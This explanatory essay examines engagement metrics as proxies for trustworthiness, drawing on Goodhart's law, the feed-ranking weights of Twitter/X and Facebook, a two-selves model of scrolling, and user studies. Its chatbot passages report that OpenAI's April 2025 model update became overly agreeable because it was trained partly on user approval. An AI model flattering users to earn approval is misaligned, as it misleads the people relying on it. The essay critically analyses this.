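# Engagement metrics as a stand-in for trustworthiness in AI products

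## Engagement, trust and trustworthiness

Engagement metrics measure what people do with a digital product, such as which links they click, how long they watch, and what they like or answer. Companies that run news feeds, video sites and chatbots collect these metrics continuously and rely on them when deciding which version of a product to keep. People usually treat a rise as good news. They infer, though they seldom spell out every step, that if users keep coming back, the product must be serving them, and that it therefore deserves their trust.

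OpenAI's public statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) comes fairly close to spelling out the inference from engagement to trustworthiness. OpenAI does not want to judge success by clicks or time spent, and remarks that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It does track whether people return each day, week or month, reasoning that this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It reasons similarly that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more from it and subscribe, and concludes that its goals and theirs are therefore aligned.

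OpenAI claims only usefulness here, but it closes by asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That is a question about whether ChatGPT deserves to be relied on, which return visits do not obviously measure. OpenAI also had a recent reason for caution, because it concedes that an update earlier in the year (the April 2025 release) had made the model too agreeable. It says it now wants to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people "liked the answer in the moment".

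OpenAI's distinction between clicks and return visits is useful. Engagement, in the narrow sense, is what users do with an item or a reply, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting or answering. Retention is whether users come back, and companies usually report it as daily, weekly or monthly active users. Approval is a user's direct rating of a chatbot's reply, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. These measures can differ for the same user. For example, someone who gets a tax question answered in forty seconds adds almost nothing to time spent but may well return the next month.

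Engagement metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Proxies can mislead even when nobody is trying to optimize them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts a case from medicine in which researchers searched patients' records for the best predictors of a future stroke. The top predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records identified strokes by billing codes, which were present only for people who had gone to a doctor and got the right tests, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

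That is a bad reading. Proxy failure is something worse, the case where pushing a proxy up eventually makes the goal itself worse.

### Trust and what would justify it

In discussions of products, the word "trust" tends to cover both trust, which is an attitude toward another party, and trustworthiness, which is a property of that party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical literature, distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when it is rational, for example because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, so a user who returns to a chatbot every day may be behaving sensibly, given what they have seen of it, and still be relying on something untrustworthy.

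People also usually trust someone or something to do a particular task. A person's daily use of a chatbot for recipes is very little evidence of whether they should rely on it to explain lab results, which is one of OpenAI's examples of helpful use.

Most philosophers model trust on trust between people, so it is unclear whether anyone can trust a product in the full sense. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks. A plainer usage is enough for products: trust is a user's attitude of relying on a product, and trustworthiness is the product's deserving that reliance. Baier's distinction still helps explain why people resent a flattering chatbot in a way they do not resent a broken clock, since a company chose how to train the chatbot.

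In the British Academy briefing note *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that it would be foolish to aim simply for more trust. She recommends aiming for "well placed trust and well placed mistrust". Her example is Bernie Madoff, who took billions of dollars from hundreds of people and got away with it for almost two decades. More trust would not have helped those people, and for most of that time his client retention would presumably have looked healthy. To place trust well, O'Neill says, people have to judge whether others are honest, competent, and reliably both. She adds that many failures of trustworthiness exploit the fact that one side knows more than the other.

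In his introduction to the same note, Colin Mayer writes that customers return again and again to brands they trust, an idea that makes retention look like evidence of trustworthiness. Mayer may well be right that trust leads customers to return. But using engagement as evidence of trustworthiness requires inferring that customers who return trust the product, and then that the product deserves their trust, which is the step Madoff's clients got wrong.

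What counts as trustworthiness is partly a matter of convention, and the official lists are broad. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary guidance on AI risk, lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system does its job correctly and consistently, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and faults, and protects privacy. People can find out how it works and what its outputs mean. It is also accountable and transparent, and it is fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check.

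NIST does not let a high score on one characteristic of trustworthiness make up for a low score on another. It calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable one. The European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, as summarized by the European Audiovisual Observatory, likewise list accountability as a separate requirement from non-discrimination and fairness. NIST's list may change, because the framework is being revised. According to a notice at the head of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

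By O'Neill's standards and these lists combined, a trustworthy product has to be honest, competent, fair and accountable. An individual user can sometimes check competence, but fairness is much harder to check because it depends on how the product treats other people. Accountability is mostly invisible until something goes wrong and somebody has to answer for it. One person's decision to return to a product is therefore probably weak evidence of its fairness or accountability.

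### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks could not control inflation directly, so they tried to control a measure of the money supply instead. Each country chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes this in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted in 2018. He writes that the oil shock and a property boom could explain some of the damage, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

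Goodhart describes his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis, though people now cite it almost as a theorem.

In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the economist G.R. Steele (1999) illustrates the mechanism with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. Steele stresses that this correlation is real. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation held only under the customs of the time, and the policy gave people a reason to depart from them. Similarly, return visits might track satisfaction quite well in a product that nobody has tuned to produce them.

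The wording that most people quote came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) examined how Britain's "audit explosion", the spread of procedures for evaluating performance, had brought university teaching, research and administration under national scrutiny. The accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had said nearly the same thing as Strathern the year before. Her sentence applies much more broadly than Goodhart's and is less cautious, because it omits his "tend to".

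Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, formulated a law similar to Goodhart's at about the same time, and arguably earlier, according to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018). Campbell's law holds that the more decision-makers use a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was judging police departments by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording complaints, or by striking bargains in which a burglar got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, including, it seems, some he had not committed. In Texarkana, school contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test.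 Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he pointed to indicators that seemed fairly resistant to corruption, such as the US census and the cost-of-living index.

The second half of Campbell's law, that using a measure to make decisions tends to corrupt the process it monitors, matters most for products. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being informative when people try to control it, which would be a nuisance for a company but need not harm anyone. In Campbell's examples of burglars and schoolchildren, the thing being measured got worse, which makes them cases of proxy failure.

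Even without cheating, managers can come to treat a measure as though it were the goal. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named this habit surrogation. For example, a manager whose job is to raise customer satisfaction begins to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. In their experiments, tying pay to the measure made surrogation worse, and surrogation persisted after the incentive was removed. Tying pay to several measures of the same strategy weakened it. A common example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling (selling further products to existing customers). Thomas and Uminsky recount that employees under intense pressure to raise that number opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent.

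Thomas and Uminsky were early in arguing that AI worsens the old problem of measures becoming targets. This is true almost by definition, because training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to make a chosen number, the cost function, as small as possible. Their paper reviews cases that are mostly failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often metrics go wrong. In one case, English hospitals faced a target for emergency waiting times. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported being seen that fast. The paper also quotes Google, which in 2012 took longer viewing on YouTube as a signal that viewers were "happier with the content they’ve found".

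### What engagement has going for it

Engagement metrics still have some value. Thomas and Uminsky say that data can correct hunches and that metrics are useful when used appropriately.

Behavioural data is plentiful and costs almost nothing to collect, since every user produces it by using the product, while surveys cover only the few who answer them. Behaviour can also be stronger evidence of what people want than their own accounts. People may tell a researcher that they want long investigative articles because it reflects well on them, but they are less likely to spend an evening reading one for that reason. Outsiders can still fake clicks, and Thomas and Uminsky describe a trade in fake reviews and followers. People also abandon products that fail them. A search engine that returned useless results or a chatbot that got every sum wrong would lose users, and the loss would show up in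 retention before any auditor had written a report.

There is also a practical argument for using engagement. Recommender systems, the software that selects items for each user from a large pool, have to optimise something. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask what that should be, if not engagement. A rule against promoting false information, for example, still leaves a news recommender with no guidance on what to promote.

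OpenAI's remark about subscriptions points to a further argument, based on incentives. The philosopher Russell Hardin based his account of trustworthiness on a similar motive. In his account, a trustworthy party takes the other side's interests into its own because it wants the relationship to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has a reason to preserve the relationship but no reason to respect an interest whose violation the women will never discover. A company that depends on renewals is in a somewhat similar position. It has a strong motive to fix problems that would make subscribers leave, and a much weaker one to fix harms that subscribers do not notice or that fall on other people.

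### Where the inference could break

The inference from "people keep using it" to "it deserves their trust" has several steps, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

1. People may use a product for reasons other than finding it good. Habit would do it, or the lack of an alternative, or a design that makes leaving tedious.
2. They may value it now and regret it later. Clicks arrive within seconds, while the effects of a year's reading or a year's advice take a year.
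3. They may be unable to judge what they got. A confident wrong answer about a lab result can please a user as much as a right one, and if nothing dramatic follows, the user never finds out.
4. A product may serve most of its users well and treat a minority badly, with hardly a trace in the total. Nor would the total reveal whether anyone answers for the harm.
5. The link between use and benefit may be sound for as long as a company only watches the number, and give way once its engineers start changing the product to raise it.

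## How an engagement number becomes what a product optimises

Software uses engagement numbers to rank a social media feed every time somebody opens the app. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes the core of most social platforms' ranking as a weighted average of predicted engagement rates. Platforms add other terms, but this average mostly determines the order.

### From a click to a ranked list

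The process starts with a log. X, formerly Twitter, lists among the parts of its older ranking system a real-time stream of everything users do. The system draws on explicit signals from users, such as likes and replies, and implicit ones, such as visits to a profile. Engineers train a model on these records to predict how likely a given user is to take each action on a given post. A formula, the value function, then turns the predictions into one score:

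score = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wn·pn

Here p1 is the predicted probability of the first action, such as a like, and w1 is the weight the company gives that action. The app sorts the candidate posts by score and shows the top ones. It logs what the user does with them, and the company trains the next version of the model on that log.

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights, and those choices show what the company counts as a good outcome. Twitter published much of its ranking code on March 31, 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the weights the most important part of the release. No major platform had published its formula before. The weights were not in the code itself because Twitter changed them too often. It had already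 changed them once by the time Narayanan wrote.

According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like in the first version was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. The replacement list, which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces, keeps a like at 0.5 and a repost at 1 but halves a reply from 27 to 13.5.

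Suppose the app has two posts to show one user. One explains what a city's latest water tests found, and the other calls anyone who still drinks tap water an idiot. This table uses invented probabilities but Twitter's weights.

| Predicted action | Weight | Informative post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20%, adds 0.100 | 6%, adds 0.030 |
| Repost | 1 | 5%, adds 0.050 | 4%, adds 0.040 |
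| Negative feedback, e.g. "not interested" | −74 | 0.1%, subtracts 0.074 | 0.8%, subtracts 0.592 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 2%, adds 0.270 | 6%, adds 0.810 |
| **Score** | | **0.346** | **0.288** |
| **Score if a reply weighs 27** | | **0.616** | **1.098** |

When a reply has a weight of 13.5, the informative post ranks slightly ahead of the provocative one, but at 27 the provocative post ranks far ahead. The order flips at a weight of about 15, with no change to the posts or the user. Neither calculation includes whether the water is safe to drink.

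The formula does correct for this by weighting negative feedback heavily. A chance of less than 1% that the user will press "not interested" lowers the provocative post's score by far more than its likes and reposts raise it. Narayanan welcomed this weighting because it lets people steer the system away from posts they do not want. But it works only if annoyed people press the button, and many presumably write an angry reply instead, which raises the post's score.

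Twitter's real formula was longer. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool built on the published weights, counts 15 types of engagement. Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the audience, because a score affects reach only through a feedback loop, in which the ranking changes what users react to and their reactions change later rankings.

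The loop also limits what a company can learn from its own logs. A user who never sees the post about water tests leaves no record of whether she would have liked it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a platform that ranks by both engagement and quality cannot infer how the two are related just from the posts it chose to show.

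There is some evidence of the loop on X. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they seemed to shape the feed much more than that share suggests. The study was observational, so it can't show on its own that the reply weight was responsible. However, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the model's reply predictions had been the "largest contributor" to users seeing ragebait, and that X had known this.

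### What X has published since 2023

Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in 2023 to keep its published code up to date. Social Media Today wrote in January 2026 that X had not done so. X had just released code for a newer system, and Musk said that the ranking had been "purely AI" since November. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that publishing part of the code would settle much, partly because the role of X's Grok model in ranking remained unclear.

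X's "purely AI" ranking used weights that people set by hand. In August 2026 X published much more code than before, including the weight given to each signal, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today listed the main weights. A like was still worth 0.5 and a repost still 1, but a reply had dropped to 5. A new follow was worth 4, and copying a post's link was worth 20. The negative weights were −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block.

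JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. So it is wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude, as some people did, that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The fall in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 also does not prove that replies matter less now than in 2023, because the two weights multiply the predictions of different models.

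Bier also said that X had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it’s a friend’s post", but gave no data for the effect. JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the user and the author follow each other, which raises the weight to 20, four times the usual figure.

The two invented posts show the effect of such a bonus. Under the August weights, and treating all negative feedback as "not interested", the informative post scores 0.21 and the provocative one 0.03 if strangers wrote them. If mutual followers wrote them, the scores are 0.51 and 0.93, so the provocative post ranks higher again. Posts that draw replies still have an advantage, but the bonus gives more of it to friends, on the plausible assumption that people mostly reply to friends for better reasons.

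X has kept adjusting its ranking system. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads every release, reported in early December 2026 that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X had also added a label for posts that fish for replies, and according to its description, predicted replies no longer count for a post with that label. Mick could not confirm that this change was live, because the last switch is missing from the public code. If the change is live, X has accepted that a likely reply doesn't always mean anyone wants the post.

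### Four things "maximise" can mean

The published weights don't show how the company chooses them. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* notes that Twitter said in 2023 only that it adjusted them to improve "platform metrics". A company could therefore rank by engagement while aiming at something else. Practitioners writing in Lawfare make roughly this objection to critics who say that platforms simply maximise engagement.

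To make the dispute more precise, Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can be said to maximise something. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop of 18 people, with seven large platforms represented.

| Level | What the company does with the number | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline goal | Sets it as a target for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
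| Holdout goal | Compares users who got a team's new features with a group that did not, usually over 6 to 12 months | Change in views, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test | Runs an A/B test for a week or two to decide whether to release one change | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function | Scores each candidate item for each user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

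A proxy that is harmless as a company-wide metric can do harm when it is used to rank individual posts. A company that tracks total comments learns roughly whether people still talk to each other on its site, and the tracking doesn't make anyone's feed worse. But if the company gives predicted comments a heavy weight in the value function, the software will search thousands of posts for the ones each person is most likely to argue with. This optimises the proxy much harder, and does so for individual posts, where the link between commenting and benefit is weakest.

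Including predicted clicks in a value function may do little damage if the company chooses the function's weights by whether users are still using the product a year later, since weights that favour clickbait would then tend to be rejected. In one experiment, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users. The most important of the removed terms demoted clickbait and sites built mainly to carry ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with views up by about 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than other users. Facebook never published the two-year result in full (Cunningham and colleagues take it from a journalist's book), so the size of the drop is unclear.

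YouTube saw something similar when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. A company that relied on a two-week test would probably have got both decisions wrong.

The obvious remedy is to choose the weights that maximise long-run retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no agreed method for doing this. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so platforms can try only a few of the possible combinations. Existing usage data gives more precise estimates, but these mix up the effect of the feed with differences between the people using it. Cunningham also notes in his earlier essay that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, whatever the company's overall aim. A company that wants satisfied long-term users can therefore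 still ship a feed that its teams tuned for short-term clicks.

*Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms disclose both their value-function weights and the internal metrics they use to judge product teams. X's weights, however detailed, cover only the first of these.

### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's experience shows what can happen when a company uses one proxy at several levels at once. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but said that time would be more valuable. The change appeared to be a move away from crude engagement.

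Facebook then had to define a meaningful interaction in numbers. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) described the point system from internal documents in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a "significant" comment or reshare was worth thirty, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Facebook organised the feed to produce more of these points and also used them to measure whether the change was succeeding. A long, bitter argument under a post would therefore have improved both the post's rank and the team's results, so neither number could have been used to check the other.

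The same article quotes internal memos in which Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate internal analysis from 2019, which found that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by Facebook's scoring system.

The weight given to the angry-face reaction has the best-documented history of any. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021) that Facebook began in 2017 to count every emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that posts which drew them kept people engaged. Facebook cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality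 news, and in September 2020 Facebook cut the weight to zero. Its data scientists then reported that users were getting less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected.

That last finding suggests that, in this case, the weight did nothing to increase user activity on Facebook, although defenders of engagement ranking sometimes argue that a platform has to accept some nastiness to keep its users. The evidence is a leaked summary of internal work, and a small reaction is much easier to give up than comments or reshares, so the finding doesn't show that every harmful weight could be removed without losing activity.

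In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. The choice of topic fits what several workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues, that high engagement is more strongly associated with low quality in political and health content than elsewhere. Two other platforms at the workshop also used modified ranking for civic and health posts.

### The same steps in a chatbot

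A chatbot has no stock of posts to rank, so its developers apply engagement numbers while training the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training sequence for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and an update makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

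The reward signals have the same role as predicted actions in a feed. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. OpenAI writes that the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes how the model behaves. Twitter made the same kind of choice about likes and replies. OpenAI has not published its weights.

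Before launching a candidate model, OpenAI tests it on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, checks it for safety, and has experienced staff talk to it and judge how it behaves. It then gives the model to a small share of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired replies, and how much they use the product.

Of the four levels, the reward signals correspond to the value function and the A/B test to the launch test. User approval can influence both. If training has pushed a model towards replies that please people without helping them, the model will tend to pass an A/B test that measures whether people are pleased, just as Facebook's points could not reveal a fault in a feed built to earn them. Catching the problem requires something other than approval, such as staff judgement or a test for that particular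 fault. OpenAI released its overly agreeable April 2025 update to GPT-4o because user results were good, despite the unease of some expert testers, and withdrew it within days.

A bad weight is also harder to deal with in a chatbot than in a feed. A feed can only pick from posts that people have written, whereas a chatbot can write new replies to suit whatever earns a high reward. Facebook could set the angry reaction's weight to zero by changing one number in a formula, but once a reward signal has shaped a chatbot, its influence is spread across the model's parameters, and the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an older one.

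## Why people engage with things they do not value

A company that tunes a feed to an engagement number assumes that people mostly engage with what they value. Economists call this revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question it with the example of a kind party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl, but could have refilled a bowl of salad without worrying.

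### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this scene into a model of a person scrolling through a feed. An impulsive self and a reflective self share control of the session, and the impulsive self reacts faster. Four quantities describe what happens:

- **p** is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.
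- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second phase the user has had enough but can't necessarily leave, because each new item may hook the impulsive self again. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from them and loses W each time. Adding the phases gives the expected session length, T, and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, S:

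T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. If nothing hooks the user (p = 0), she looks at 5 items on average, gains 1 from each, and ends with S = 5. Now suppose the company finds content that she values just as much but finds harder to put down. At p = 0.5 she stays for 6 items and S falls to 4, because she gives up 1 to look at the extra item and gets nothing from it. At p = 5/6 she stays for 10 items, only 5 of which she wanted, and S is 0. If p rises any further, a visit leaves her worse off than staying away, and she quits, because her reflective self also decides whether to open the app.

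The company sees session length but not S. Average sessions grow from 5 to 6 to 10 items, which looks like steady improvement, and then the user leaves altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They also prove that, whatever the numbers, if a company can change only p, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

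A platform can promote things its users do not value even if it isn't greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy, and that maximises T because it has no data on S. Similarly, a well-meaning outsider who wrote a free browser plug-in to re-rank a feed by the user's past activity would end up promoting whatever kept the user scrolling. Changing a company's incentives would therefore not be enough to fix the problem, although the desire to sell advertising can make it worse.

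### When longer sessions are good for the user

Sessions get longer when moreishness increases, but also when content gets better, so a company can't simply treat longer sessions as a bad sign. The table applies the two formulas to several changes a company might make, with W at 1 throughout.

| Change to the content | p | q | v | Session length T | Net benefit S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
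| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Harder to put down, and better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Much harder to put down | 5/6 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for much longer | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

A session of 10 items can give the user a benefit of 10, 2 or nothing. An A/B test that measured only session length would score all three outcomes the same.

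In the padded case, the user is not acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when a single short video would have been enough. The user sensibly keeps watching because she hasn't yet learned what she came for, but each video gives her less than the short one would. They prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

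Moreishness is not always bad, since content that is hard to put down is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises by as much as p does, starting from p = 0, q = 0.8 and v = 2. The user's benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is near 0.55. It falls back to 5 at p = 0.8, where she looks at 9 items, and to zero at about p = 0.9, where she looks at more than 14. Session length rises throughout. A company that correctly noticed engagement and satisfaction rising together early on could still raise p well past the point where the user benefits most.

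Kleinberg and colleagues also find that engagement is nearly as good a guide as measuring benefit directly if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always stays within 0.02 of 2, and the best content for the user would hold her for 5 items, then choosing the most engaging content reduces her benefit of roughly 5 by at most about 0.3. Those conditions might hold for a library of recorded lectures on one subject, but they are much less likely to hold for a feed that mixes friends' wedding photos with strangers' arguments.

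The model also suggests why a company might reject a feature that helps its users. The user at p = 5/6 gets nothing from her 10 items. A company could replace a fifth of her feed with reminders to take a break, which have no value in themselves and neither hook users nor satisfy their interest. By the model's rule for mixing content, p would fall to 0.67 and v to 1.6, while q would rise to 0.84. Her sessions would shrink from 10 items to 8.25, but her benefit would rise from 0 to 1.75. A team with a target for session length would see an 18% drop and remove the reminders.

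The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is a philosophical choice. Someone who intends to watch documentaries but always ends up watching comedy may be wrong about what they enjoy. The model also assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth, so nobody keeps using a product that harms them on balance. People who misjudge this, or who keep visiting out of habit, could end up worse off than the model allows. Finally, the model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do.

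### What users report

Some people describe a gap between the news they want and the news they engage with. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. All of them had said they wanted high-quality news but had then engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable. They mostly blamed the feed, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. When they arranged a feed for an imaginary person, the result was of higher quality than a comparison feed built to maximise engagement, and they found it more satisfying. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded people who did not have one. People may also have better intentions when choosing for somebody else than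 when choosing for themselves.

People engage with posts they do not want more of for considered reasons as well as on impulse. Adolescents interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* described engaging with posts out of curiosity, concern or disagreement, or to support somebody, and then getting more posts of the same kind. For example, a teenager might choose to comment on a friend's alarming post to ask if she is all right, and the feed may then show the teenager more alarming posts. The link between commenting and seeing more such posts is the interviewees' understanding of how feeds work, but it is consistent with how platforms use comments in ranking.

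Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The company also surveyed users on whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that the posts with the highest reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, got more "bad for the world" answers than average and fewer "good for the world" ones. Reach depends on more than engagement, so this does not isolate the effect of ranking. The survey does measure whether users think a post is harmful, which session length and personal satisfaction do not, since a user can enjoy a post and still think it does harm.

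### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

A divisive feed is not enough to show that an algorithm is exploiting the user. She may have chosen to follow divisive people, or she may prefer the angrier posts from the accounts she follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow, and asked the users which posts they wanted.

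In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first 10 tweets the algorithm would have shown, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author was hostile to the other side.

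The algorithm's picks were angrier and more partisan. In an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm selected expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the reader's or the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. After reading the algorithm's picks, users felt worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge what the tweets expressed, and the results were similar.

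Twitter's own experiments had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but users wanted the algorithm's political tweets slightly less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Across all tweets, political or not, users preferred the algorithm's picks by 0.06 standard deviations, which is barely a difference.

The algorithmic feed made readers a little happier (0.12 standard deviations), but also angrier (0.27), sadder and more anxious. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry because companies test their rankings partly by whether users come back. The feed seems to have selected posts that provoked feelings of any kind, anger much more than the others.

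Milli and colleagues then built a feed based on users' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, then kept the 10 highest-scoring of each user's roughly 20 tweets. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those the algorithm chose. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

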